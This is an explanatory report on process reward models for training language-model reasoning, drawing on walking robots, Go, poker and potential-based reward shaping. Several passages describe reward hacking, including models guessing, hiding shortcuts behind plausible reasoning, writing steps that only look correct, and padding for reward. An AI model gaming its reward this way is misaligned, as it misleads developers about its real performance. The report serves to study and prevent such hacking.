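# Process reward models for language model reasoning: why intermediate rewards can help training, and when they reduce reward hacking

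## What is a process reward model?

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine learning model that scores the intermediate steps of a solution, rather than only its final answer. Researchers built PRMs for large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which solve math and programming problems by writing out their reasoning line by line. Developers improve these language models with reinforcement learning. The language model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the better attempts more likely. The grade is usually one number at the end, 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and a PRM adds grades for the intermediate steps.

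*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of grading on a task in ordinary language. Much of the vocabulary comes from that work.

### A solution as a series of decisions

Take a small problem. A shirt costs $20, the shop takes 25% off, and a 10% sales tax then applies to the reduced price. What does the buyer pay? Suppose a language model writes:

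1. The discount is 25% of 20, which is 5.
2. The reduced price is 20 − 5 = 15.
3. The tax is 10% of 20, which is 2.
4. The total is 15 + 2 = 17.

The right total is 16.50. The model charged tax on the old price, when 10% of 15 is 1.50.

Reinforcement learning treats this text as a series of decisions. At each decision, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next piece of text. A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or word fragment, and Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, treat each token as an action. Uesato and colleagues instead treat each step, meaning one line of the solution, as an action. In both cases, the next state is the old text with the new piece added to the end. The model being trained is called the policy, and it gives a probability to each possible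 next token or step. A rollout is one complete attempt sampled from the policy, such as the four lines above.

An outcome reward is a single reward at the end of a rollout. In Han and Hu's formulation every token earns zero except the last, which carries the whole grade. The return from any point is the sum of the rewards from there to the end, so with an outcome reward alone the return of the shirt solution is 0 whether one counts from the first line or the last. (Training on language models normally applies no discount to later rewards, because the grade belongs to the answer as a whole.)

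The value of a state is the expected return if the policy continues from that state. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) defines it as the expected final reward given the text so far. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise, the value is the probability of reaching the right answer. The advantage of a step is the change in expected return from before the step to after it. The table gives invented but plausible values for the shirt solution, assuming a policy that solves the problem three times in four.

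| Step | Outcome reward | Process label | Value after the step | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | – | – | 0.75 | – |
| 1. Discount is 5 | 0 | correct | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 2. Price is 15 | 0 | correct | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 3. Tax is 2 | 0 | first error | 0.10 | −0.80 |
| 4. Total is 17 | 0 | follows the error | 0.00 | −0.10 |

The outcome reward column holds nothing but zeros. The process labels single out line 3, and so do the advantages, which add up to −0.75. That total is no accident. *OPPO* (2026) sets out the identity behind it: if each advantage is the change in value from one point to the next, the intermediate values cancel in the sum and leave the final reward minus the starting value,

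$$\sum_{t} A_t = R - V_0 .$$

So there is a fixed amount of credit or blame, here 0 − 0.75, to divide among the steps. Working out how much each step was responsible for is called credit assignment. It would be easy if we knew the values in the fourth column, but training has to estimate them, and the outcome gives only the total.

Four lines is also very short for a solution. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical rollout at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 10,000 to 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics. If only the final answer is graded, the model gets one bit of feedback for the whole rollout.

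### The policy gradient

Most reinforcement learning on language models uses some version of one formula, the policy gradient. Write $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the probability that the policy, with parameters $\theta$, gives to action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, $A_t$ for the advantage of that action, and $J(\theta)$ for the expected reward. Then

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t \, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

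For each token or step in a rollout, the update changes the parameters to make that choice more likely, in proportion to the advantage. If the advantage is negative, the update makes the choice less likely instead. The expectation is an average over rollouts, which training approximates with a limited sample.

The true advantage is unknown, so algorithms approximate it with the return minus a baseline, which is an estimate of the policy's usual return. Han and Hu show why this is valid. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one, so giving every answer the same bonus does not change the average update to the policy. Subtracting a baseline therefore leaves the average update unchanged, as long as the baseline does not depend on the answer it applies to, and can make the update much less noisy.

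Three algorithms common in the literature differ in where they get the baseline. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains a second network, usually about as large as the policy, to predict the value at every token. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group.

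Suppose the policy attempts the shirt problem four times and only the rollout above fails. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0. RLOO gives the failed rollout an advantage of 0 − 1 = −1. GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 0.75 and divides by the standard deviation of 0.43, which gives about −1.7. Both methods assign the same advantage to every token in the rollout, so they penalize the correct discount calculation as much as the mistaken tax.

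The three successful rollouts each have a GRPO advantage of about +0.58, and the failed one has about −1.7. If all four open with the same line, the updates to that line roughly cancel, because 3 × 0.58 is about 1.7. They should cancel, since a line that all four share cannot explain why one failed. Outcome rewards therefore assign credit by comparing many rollouts, which gets harder as solutions grow longer and share less text. PPO has a separate estimate for each token and could in principle do better, but *DeepSeekMath* points out that a reward at the last token alone makes it difficult to train a value network that is accurate at the earlier tokens.

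### Outcome and process reward models

A program can check the shirt answer without a trained model, by comparing 17 with 16.50. A verifier is anything that checks a solution, such as an answer matcher, a test suite or a neural network. Trained models are useful when there is no reference answer or when the solution is unfinished.

An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to predict whether a whole solution is correct. In the version that Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats as standard, the ORM outputs a probability $p_t$ at each of the $T$ tokens, and every token has the same target: $z = 1$ if the final answer is right and $z = 0$ if it is wrong. The training loss for one solution is

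$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORM}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[z \log p_t + (1-z)\log(1-p_t)\Big].$$

A PRM has a separate target for each of the $K$ steps: $y_i = 1$ if step $i$ is correct and $y_i = 0$ if it is not. With $q_i$ for the probability of correctness that the PRM gives to step $i$, having read the problem and all the earlier steps, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRM}} = -\sum_{i=1}^{K}\Big[y_i \log q_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-q_i)\Big].$$

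Both are cross-entropy losses, which are small when the model gives a high probability to the true label. If a step is correct, a prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a prediction of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The formulas are nearly the same, but the labels differ. On the shirt solution, the ORM's target is 0 at every token, including those in the correct first line. The PRM's targets for the first three lines are 1, 1 and 0.

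Line 4 is hard to label because it correctly adds 15 and 2 to get 17, but uses a wrong number from an earlier step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the correctness of a step can become ambiguous after an earlier mistake. Uesato and colleagues ask whether the steps *so far* are correct, so line 4 counts as incorrect. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, an influential OpenAI paper, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) stop labelling at the first incorrect step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* has the PRM predict the position of the first error, which here is line 3. All three conventions agree on where the solution fails, and all need a source of labels. In the early work, paid human annotators supplied them.

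Like a PRM, an ORM produces scores partway through a solution. The words "outcome" and "process" describe what the labels record, not necessarily what the model learns. Uesato and colleagues found that their ORM's predictions agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the final-answer labels it was trained on, though they warn that this may be specific to their dataset. An ORM also closely resembles PPO's value network. Lambert distinguishes the two by their training data: an ORM learns offline from fixed labels, while a value network keeps learning from the policy's latest rollouts.

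Scores also differ in how much text each one covers. A step-level PRM gives one score per line, at the line's last token. To train with these scores, *DeepSeekMath* normalises them across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and every later one, so all tokens in a line get the same credit. A token-level reward gives each token its own score. In line 3 of the shirt solution, the only wrong token is the 20 in "10% of 20", but a step-level score also penalises the harmless words around it.

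### Two uses and two claims

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the uses of PRMs into two groups. In the first, a PRM chooses among finished solutions or guides a search for them, and the policy stays unchanged. Lightman and colleagues used a PRM this way, deliberately keeping the model that wrote the solutions fixed. That model wrote many solutions to each problem, the PRM scored each solution by multiplying the probabilities for its steps, and the top-scoring solution became the answer. The selected answers were correct on 78.2% of a representative set of problems from MATH, a dataset of difficult mathematics questions.

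The other use of a PRM is training, where its scores become rewards for updating the policy. The rest of this report is about training. A PRM's success at selection is weak evidence that it will work as a training reward, because selection leaves the policy unchanged, while training gradually shifts it towards whatever scores well, including solutions that score well by mistake.

Such mistakes make reward hacking possible, which means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task better. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes it as the model exploiting a weakness in how success is evaluated. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) says that hacking makes the proxy reward, which training maximises, diverge from the true reward, which measures what the developers wanted and is often unavailable. Hacking can be as simple as guessing. If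 the shirt question were multiple choice with four options, a random guess would earn full marks a quarter of the time. The same paper also describes an implicit form, in which the model takes a shortcut and writes plausible reasoning that conceals it.

Supporters of process rewards make two claims about their use in training. The first is that intermediate rewards make training faster and steadier. Zheng and colleagues credit PRMs with "more stable credit assignment and faster policy learning". Lightman and colleagues give a reason to expect a similar benefit. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so learning only that a solution failed adds little information compared with learning where it failed. Their argument was about training a reward model, however, and may not carry over to training a policy.

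The second claim is that process rewards reduce reward hacking. Lightman and colleagues argue that step-by-step supervision is inherently safer because it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, rather than using the outcome as a proxy for it. A PRM that checks for the discount and the tax would give little reward to a guess at the shirt price. But a PRM is also a proxy, and Lightman and colleagues note that a system that relies on a reward model "is only as reliable as the reward model itself". An answer matcher rejects 17 however well the solution reads, whereas a PRM is a neural network that makes errors, and a policy trained against it may learn to write steps that only look correct.

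## What do walking robots, Go and poker show about intermediate rewards?

Researchers gave simulated walking robots, Go programs and poker programs feedback on intermediate steps long before they trained language models to reason. These are precedents for process reward models, but they work differently from one another. For a walking robot, a designer writes a reward for every instant. Go has no reward before the end of the game, so the programs learned to predict the result from each position. In poker, researchers use intermediate values to take luck out of a result without changing its average. A process reward model's scores could serve any of these three purposes, and the consequences of a wrong score depend on which one.

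### Walking robots: a reward at every time step

Suppose a four-legged robot in a simulator has to reach a line 10 metres away. The obvious reward is 1 for crossing the line and 0 otherwise. But training starts from a policy that moves the joints more or less at random, so the robot twitches or falls over. Even if it had a one in ten chance of getting through each further metre, which is generous, it would reach the line only once in ten billion attempts on average. Until it does, every attempt gets a reward of 0, so no attempt is better than the average and the policy has nothing to learn from.

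Designers get round this by paying for movement itself. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, gave their simulated quadruped this reward at each time step:

$$r = v_x + 0.05\,n_z - 0.01\,\lVert u \rVert^2 .$$

Here $v_x$ is the forward velocity, $n_z$ runs from 1 when the torso is upright to −1 when it is upside down, and $u$ is the list of torques at the joints, so the last term roughly penalizes energy use. A robot that stands still with no torque at its joints earns 0.05. If it walks at 1 metre per second with $\lVert u \rVert^2 = 4$, it earns 1 + 0.05 − 0.04 = 1.01. An attempt that lurches half a metre forward before falling now scores better than one that falls on the spot, so even the first batch of attempts contains something to reinforce.

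Velocity added up over time is distance, so the first term gradually rewards the same progress that a reward at the finish line would. This is a large part of why it works so well. The designer added the other two terms as hints about how a walking body should look and how hard it should work.

Heess and colleagues wanted to know which skills such a simple reward could produce. They trained a two-legged walker that moved only in a vertical plane, the quadruped, and a humanoid with 21 actuated joints on courses with hurdles, gaps, platforms and walls. A program generated a new course for each attempt. The reward formula differed a little between bodies, but they did not change it to bring out particular skills. The walker learned to jump hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms. The quadruped learned to turn left and right around walls, although the main reward was for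 moving forward. A dense reward therefore does not have to specify each behaviour if the environment is varied enough that the behaviour earns more reward.

Rewarding forward velocity did not remove the need for luck. Heess and colleagues point out that the robot has to clear an obstacle by chance now and then to learn from it, and that the probability is minuscule if every hurdle is tall. In front of a tall hurdle, forward velocity is zero whatever the robot tries, so the reward is sparse again. They compared a course that mixed high and low hurdles at random with one whose hurdles grew gradually taller, and the policy improved faster on the gradual course.

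The humanoid gave more trouble. Its formula capped the reward for speed, usually at 4 metres per second, and added 0.02 per time step, which encouraged it to stay upright because a fall ended the attempt. Even so, it tended to exploit gaps in the task specification or settle into odd gaits, and the results varied a good deal from one random seed to the next. Heess and colleagues describe hand-designed locomotion rewards in general as brittle: a slight change in the formula can produce behaviour that nobody expected. (The best-known case is a simulated bicycle that rode in circles to keep collecting a reward for progress.)

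Today's designers more often reward a robot for matching a commanded velocity than for going as fast as it can. *Bridging the Gap* (2026) gives a common form,

$$r = w \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert c - v\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $c$ is the commanded velocity, $v$ the actual one and $\sigma = 0.5$. For three small quadrupeds the weight $w$ is 1.5. If the command is 1 metre per second, a robot that stands still earns about 0.03, one at half speed earns 0.55, and one at the right speed earns the full 1.5. Going half a metre per second too fast also earns 0.55, so the term gives no incentive to sprint.

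It is unsettled how many other reward terms the designer should specify. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) uses a weighted sum of 14 terms for a quadruped and 16 for a humanoid. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) reports that humanoid rewards have traditionally often had more than 20 terms, but that a much smaller set produced robust walking on rough terrain for two different humanoids, with policies that also ran on real hardware. *LoComposition* (2026) reduces the reward for a quadruped to velocity tracking minus mechanical power, handles hardware limits separately, and lets the gait emerge.

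All of these formulas require the robot's velocity. A simulator provides it, but Bohlinger and Peters (2026) note in *STRIDE* that a real robot cannot measure its body's velocity without external motion capture or a well-calibrated estimator. Progress can therefore be hard to measure even when it is a physical quantity. *STRIDE* instead rewards the robot for following a commanded pattern of acceleration, which an onboard sensor can measure. In simulation, two humanoids learned to walk this way from 14 minutes' worth of samples.

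### Go: learning what a position is worth

Go players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board. A position offers roughly 250 legal moves, and a game lasts roughly 150 moves and is scored only at the end. The designers of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional on the full board without a handicap, used no intermediate rewards, though they could easily have invented some, such as a point for each captured stone. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) set the reward to zero at every time step before the last, then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.

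They first trained a policy network to imitate expert human moves, and then improved it with the policy gradient. In the basic version of that second stage, every move in a won game counted as +1 and every move in a lost game as −1, however good the move was. This is a pure outcome reward, and the improved network won more than 80% of its games against the one that only imitated. It had two advantages over the robot that never reaches the line. Its opponents were earlier versions of the same network, so wins and losses were both common from the start, and games were quick to play. The second stage used 10,000 batches of 128 games, about 1.3 million in all, and took one day on 50 graphics processors.

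Imitation and self-play produced a policy but no way to evaluate individual positions, so Silver and colleagues trained a second network, the value network, to predict the final result from the position on the board. It learned from pairs of a position $s$ and a result $z$ by minimising the squared error $(z - v(s))^2$. A single result is weak evidence of how good a position was, because a player may have thrown away a winning position 50 moves later. But the prediction that minimises squared error is the average result. If the network cannot distinguish 100 positions, and 60 of them led to wins (+1) for the player to move and 40 to losses (−1), its best prediction for all of them is (60 − 40)/100 = +0.2.

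Once every position has a value, a move can be valued by how much it changes that value. Suppose a move takes the value of Black's position from +0.2 (a 60% chance of winning) to −0.1 (a 45% chance). The move lowers Black's chance of winning by 15 percentage points, regardless of who wins the game. This is the same calculation as the advantage column for the shirt problem, and only the final score is supplied by hand.

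When Silver and colleagues trained the value network on all the positions from complete games, it memorised the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. Neighbouring positions differ by one stone and share the same result, so a game of 150 moves provides far fewer than 150 independent examples. They fixed this by training on one position from each of 30 million separate self-play games, which brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234. Training an outcome reward model with one final label for every token of a solution presumably carries the same risk of memorisation.

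AlphaGo then used the values to look ahead. Before each move it ran many simulations with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the moves with the best average value so far, plus a bonus for moves that the policy network considers likely and the search has seldom tried.
2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, evaluate it with the value network, play the game out quickly to the end with a simple policy, and take the mean of the two results.
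3. Add that number to the running average of every move on the path.

If three simulations pass through a move and end in evaluations of 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1, the move's average is 0.1. After the last simulation, the program plays the move it has visited most often. With the value network and no playouts, AlphaGo was stronger than every other Go program. The version that used both beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none.

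Most of this benefit came from search during play. Silver and colleagues also tried the value network as a baseline in policy-gradient training and reported only a small boost. That use is closer to what process rewards are meant to do for language models.

The successor program put the search inside the training loop. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe AlphaGo Zero (2017), which started from random play and used no human games. One network outputs both a list of move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$. At each turn of a self-play game the program runs 1,600 simulations, and the share of visits that each move receives gives a second, usually much better, list of probabilities $\pi$. Training minimises

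$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2 .$$

The first term pulls the value towards the actual winner, the second pulls the move probabilities towards the search's choices, and the third keeps the network's weights small. Only the value is fitted directly to the game's result. The policy gets a separate target at every move from a search guided by values learned from earlier results. Over many games, the single +1 or −1 at the end of each game therefore leads to detailed feedback on each move.

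After training for about three days on 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the world-class professional Lee Sedol. Its designers wrote no rewards for individual moves. They report building in knowledge of the rules, the scoring, and the board's grid shape and symmetries.

In a comparison relevant to human step labels, the same team trained a network of the same design to imitate human experts. It predicted experts' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. Agreeing with good players move by move turned out to be a different skill from winning. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero concentrated greedily on capturing stones, as human beginners do, but it later stopped doing so. An added reward for captures might well have kept it playing that way.

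### Poker: separating the decision from the deal

Go has no randomness or hidden information. In poker, the cards often make a good decision lose or a bad one win.

Suppose two poker players, Ann and Ben, have 100 chips each. Ann goes all-in, betting all her chips, and Ben calls. The betting is over, but some cards are still to come. Given their hands, Ann has an 80% chance of winning 100 chips and a 20% chance of losing 100, so her expected gain is 80 − 20 = 60 chips. The standard deviation of her result is 80 chips, so someone who judged her play by results alone would need 256 such hands to bring the standard error of the average down to 5 chips.

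A simple way to remove the noise from the remaining cards is to credit Ann with her expected 60 chips once the betting is over, whatever cards fall. The average stays the same. Ben is scored as losing 60 chips on this hand even if the last card wins it for him.

Earlier in a hand nobody can calculate the expectation exactly, since it depends on how both players will go on to bet. Poker researchers use an estimate, $u$, and correct the result for each card that chance deals:

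$$\text{corrected result} = \text{result} + \mathbb{E}[u] - u(\text{card dealt}).$$

The estimate can be poor. Suppose that in the all-in hand it is +80 for Ann when a winning card falls and −60 when a losing one does, while the true values are +100 and −100. The expected estimate is 0.8 × 80 − 0.2 × 60 = 52.

| Cards | Probability | Result | Estimate $u$ | Correction (52 − $u$) | Corrected result |
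|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann wins | 0.8 | +100 | +80 | −28 | +72 |
| Ann loses | 0.2 | −100 | −60 | +112 | +12 |

The corrected results still average 60, and their standard deviation has fallen from 80 to 24. The average does not change because the correction averages zero whatever the estimate, as long as the card probabilities are right. A bad estimate removes less noise, and a very bad one can add noise, but no estimate can favour either player in the long run.

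*AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) extends this correction from the dealer's cards to the players' own choices. Good poker involves random choices, such as when to bluff, and a player can get lucky with the timing. If a player's strategy is known, as it is for a computer program, the same formula applies to that player's actions. AIVAT also averages over the private cards that the program could have held. Burch, Schmid and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased, which matters to them because it means players cannot make themselves look better by adapting their play to the method of estimation.

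They needed such a tool because matches against people are slow. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals over seven days and lost by a margin that professionals consider huge, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance. The table gives the standard deviation per hand, in chips, from the researchers' experiments. Leduc hold'em is a tiny research game with a six-card deck. In its first column, both players use the strategy used to compute the value estimates, and in its second, the opponent calls or raises at random.

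| Method | Leduc, estimates fit the players | Leduc, random opponent | No-limit Texas hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | 3.51 | 5.76 | 25.96 |
| Correcting for dealt cards only | 2.33 | 4.41 | 21.29 |
| The same, averaged over unseen alternatives | 1.93 | 4.30 | 16.07 |
| AIVAT, one player's strategy known | 0.006 | 1.44 | 8.10 |

AIVAT removes almost all of the noise when its values are nearly perfect, and three quarters of it when they fit only one of the players. For full-sized hold'em, Burch and colleagues had only rough values from a drastically simplified version of the game, but AIVAT still cut the standard deviation by 68%. The number of hands needed grows with the square of the standard deviation, so this cut means about a tenth as many hands give the same confidence.

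The best-known test came with DeepStack, a program for two-player no-limit hold'em. In *DeepStack*, Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) had it play 44,852 hands against 33 professionals. Winnings are measured in milli-big-blinds, thousandths of the larger forced bet that starts each hand, and professionals regard 50 per hand as a sizable margin. Measured by chips alone, DeepStack won 492 per hand, a little over 4 standard deviations from zero. The AIVAT estimate was 486, more than 20 standard deviations from zero. DeepStack had been slightly lucky, but the evidence that it was the better player was now much stronger.

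AIVAT used DeepStack's own neural network for its value estimates and reduced the standard deviation by 85%, compared with 68% in the earlier experiment. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that better value estimates generally give lower variance. With an 85% reduction, counting chips would take roughly 44 times as many hands to reach the same precision. This let Moravčík and colleagues draw conclusions about individual opponents from 3,000 hands each. Of the 11 professionals who finished their matches, DeepStack beat 10 by a statistically significant margin.

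Researchers used AIVAT to evaluate DeepStack, not to train it. Schmid, Burch and colleagues (2018) extended the approach from evaluation to learning in *Variance Reduction in Monte Carlo Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. Counterfactual regret minimization is the standard way to compute a poker strategy. The program plays against itself repeatedly, calculates the regret for each alternative at each decision (how much better that alternative would have done), and shifts towards the alternatives with the highest regret. Going through every branch each time is too slow for large games, so a Monte Carlo version samples a few branches and scales up the results.

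That scaling is noisy. Suppose an action is worth 10 chips and the program samples it half the time. It records 20 when it samples the action and 0 when it does not, which is right on average and wrong every time. The new method keeps a baseline $b$ for each action, a running average of what the action has been worth so far. If the program samples the action with probability $\xi$ and observes a value $x$, it records

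$$b + \frac{x - b}{\xi},$$

and if it does not sample the action it records $b$. With a baseline of 9, the two records are 9 + 1/0.5 = 11 and 9. They still average 10, and the swing has shrunk from 20 chips to 2. The program then passes the corrected values back up the sequence of decisions, so that estimates for early decisions rest on later ones that are already less noisy.

On Leduc poker, the variance of the estimates fell by three orders of magnitude. The best variant played as well after one million iterations as the ordinary method did after hundreds of millions, a 250-fold speedup. Schmid and colleagues also prove that a perfect baseline would reduce the variance to zero, and their learned baseline performed almost as well as a perfect one after a million iterations. *Low-Variance and Zero-Variance Baselines for Extensive-Form Games* (2019) later improved on their baselines and reached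 good strategies even faster.

Of the three cases, poker gives the clearest evidence that better intermediate values can speed up learning without changing the goal. But Leduc is a very small game, so the program could store a separate baseline for each action in each situation, which is impossible for text. Another reason not to expect a 250-fold gain elsewhere is that nearly all of it depended on combining these action-specific baselines with passing the corrected values upwards, and Schmid and colleagues note that such baselines have brought little or no improvement over a single baseline per state in ordinary reinforcement learning. They suspect that randomness in the game itself partly explains the difference.

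### What carries over to written reasoning

A solution to a hard mathematics problem can be tens of thousands of tokens long, compared with 150 moves in a game of Go, and it too is graded only at the end. When a problem is so hard that every attempt fails, the policy, like the walking robot, gets no reward to learn from.

A model that guesses correctly on a multiple-choice question is like Ben when he gets lucky on the last card. The remedy in poker is to grade the position rather than the result. For text, that means going back to the line before the guess, sampling many continuations and counting how many end correctly. If there are four options and the model has made no real progress, about a quarter will. Restarting from that line is simple, but each continuation takes computation.

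Text generation, however, has no equivalent of poker's random deal. Once the model has chosen a token, the next state is fixed, so all the randomness comes from the model's own sampling, and developers can read the exact probabilities. In principle, AIVAT's correction for a player's own actions would apply, but it requires a good value for each token the model might have written instead, which is missing.

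Averaging also cannot expose an error that always leads to the right answer. In the shirt problem, a model might add the 10% tax to the full $20 first, to get $22, and then take off the 25% discount, to get $16.50. The answer is correct because the order of the two multiplications makes no difference, so the first step would score highly if judged by its results. A strict annotator would mark that step wrong, since the problem states that the tax applies to the reduced price. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, but no similar rules determine whether one English sentence follows from another. In formal proof languages, however, software can check each line.

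A half-finished argument has no measure of progress like a walking robot's velocity. The closest equivalent to distance covered is the number of lines written, and rewarding that would produce padding. Someone therefore has to supply a judgement of each step, either by labelling steps or by training a model to estimate their value, and some of those judgements will be wrong.

The most important difference between the three cases is what happens to mistakes. In poker, the known probabilities make them cancel out on average, so a wrong estimate only adds noise. AlphaGo Zero kept playing games to the end, and the actual results corrected its wrong values. But when a designer writes a flawed term into a robot's reward, nothing corrects it, and the robot learns whatever behavior the formula rewards. Developers who simply add a PRM's scores to the reward have the same problem as the robot's designer,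 and their measure of progress is a neural network's estimate rather than a velocity that a simulator can calculate.

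## When can rewards be added without changing the goal?

Intermediate rewards are meant to help a policy learn the same task faster, but they can accidentally teach it a different one. In a classic case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. According to their account, quoted by Klassen (2016) in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

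Some invented numbers show why circling earned more reward than riding to the goal. Suppose the goal is 1,000 metres away, each metre closer earns 1 point, and arriving earns another 100. Riding straight there earns 1,100 points and ends the attempt. On a circle of radius 30 metres around the start, the distance to the goal varies between 970 and 1,030 metres, so each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres away again. Moving away loses no points, so each lap earns 60. After 19 laps the bicycle has 1,140 points, more than the straight ride earns, and it can keep circling.

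### Paying for the change in a score

The obvious repair is to charge for the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a general version of this repair always works. Give every state $s$ a score $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which can be any function of the state. Whenever the policy moves from $s$ to $s'$, add the reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

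Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step of delay. With this method, called potential-based shaping, the policies that were best without $F$ are still the best with it, whatever potential the designer chooses.

With $\gamma = 1$ the proof takes a few lines. Let an attempt pass through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$. The added rewards come to

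$$\big(\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)\big) + \dots + \big(\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})\big) = \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every score in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Now set the score of the last state to zero. The attempt's return is then its original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever happened on the way. All policies start from the same state, so they all lose the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

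If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance to the goal, the half of a lap that heads towards the goal earns 60 points and the other half loses 60, so a full lap earns zero. Riding straight to the goal raises the potential from −1,000 to 0 and earns 1,000 points.

If training discounts later rewards, the shaping formula must use the same $\gamma$, and a step that makes no progress can then receive a reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a bicycle standing still 1,000 metres from the goal receives 0.99 × (−1,000) + 1,000 = 10 points at every step. But 10 points a step forever, discounted at 0.99, add up to 1,000, the same total as riding to the goal. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) makes the general point that individual moves around a loop may earn positive rewards, but no policy can raise its total by looping.

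### The last state and the converse

The theorem requires the final state's potential to be zero. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings. One earns a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. If the state before them has potential 0 and $\gamma = 1$, the shaped rewards are 1,000 and 110, so the policy learns to prefer the ending that earns 0. Setting both final potentials to zero makes the rewards 0 and 100 again. Leaving out the shaping reward on the last move is not enough, because the same imbalance can occur one state earlier.

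The rule also covers attempts that stop because time runs out. Suppose this happens while the bicycle is circling 970 metres from the goal. Its last potential becomes 0 instead of −970, so its shaping rewards total 1,000, the same as for a bicycle that arrived. The two attempts differ only in the original 100 points for arriving, so the goal is unchanged. MIT's *Recitation 4 Handout* (2022) points out that if the shaping reward were the only reward, every policy would be optimal.

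Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive constant, adding any reward that is not a change in some potential can make a worse policy come out best, unless the designer knows more about the environment. The reason is easiest to see with $\gamma = 1$. With such a reward, two routes between the same two states must earn different totals of added reward, say 5 and 3. (If all routes between two states earned the same total, those totals would define a potential.) Suppose the original rewards total 0 on the first route and 1 on the second. The second route is better under the original rewards, but with the added rewards the first earns 5 and the second earns 4.

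This result covers what is safe in every environment, but other rewards can be safe in particular ones. Bahrpeyma describes a wider class for tasks that end, in which a bonus can take any form as long as later deductions fully cancel it before the attempt ends. Looser schemes have a mixed record. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) reports that researchers published a method in 2015 for converting any reward into a potential-based one, and that others showed in 2022 that the conversion can change the best policy.

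### Scoring a written solution

This example uses a correct solution to the same shirt problem. Each step's score is a PRM's estimate of the probability that the solution will end in the right answer. One scheme gives each step its score as the reward, and the other gives it the change in score, often called a progress reward.

| Step | Score after the step | Paying the score | Paying the change |
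|---|---|---|---|
| (prompt only) | 0.75 | – | – |
| 1. The discount is 5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | +0.05 |
| 2. The reduced price is 15 | 0.90 | 0.90 | +0.10 |
| 3. The tax is 1.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | +0.05 |
| 4. The total is 16.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | +0.05 |
| *Total for four steps* | | *3.65* | *+0.25* |
| 5. So, as shown above, the total is 16.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| *Total for five steps* | | *4.65* | *+0.25* |

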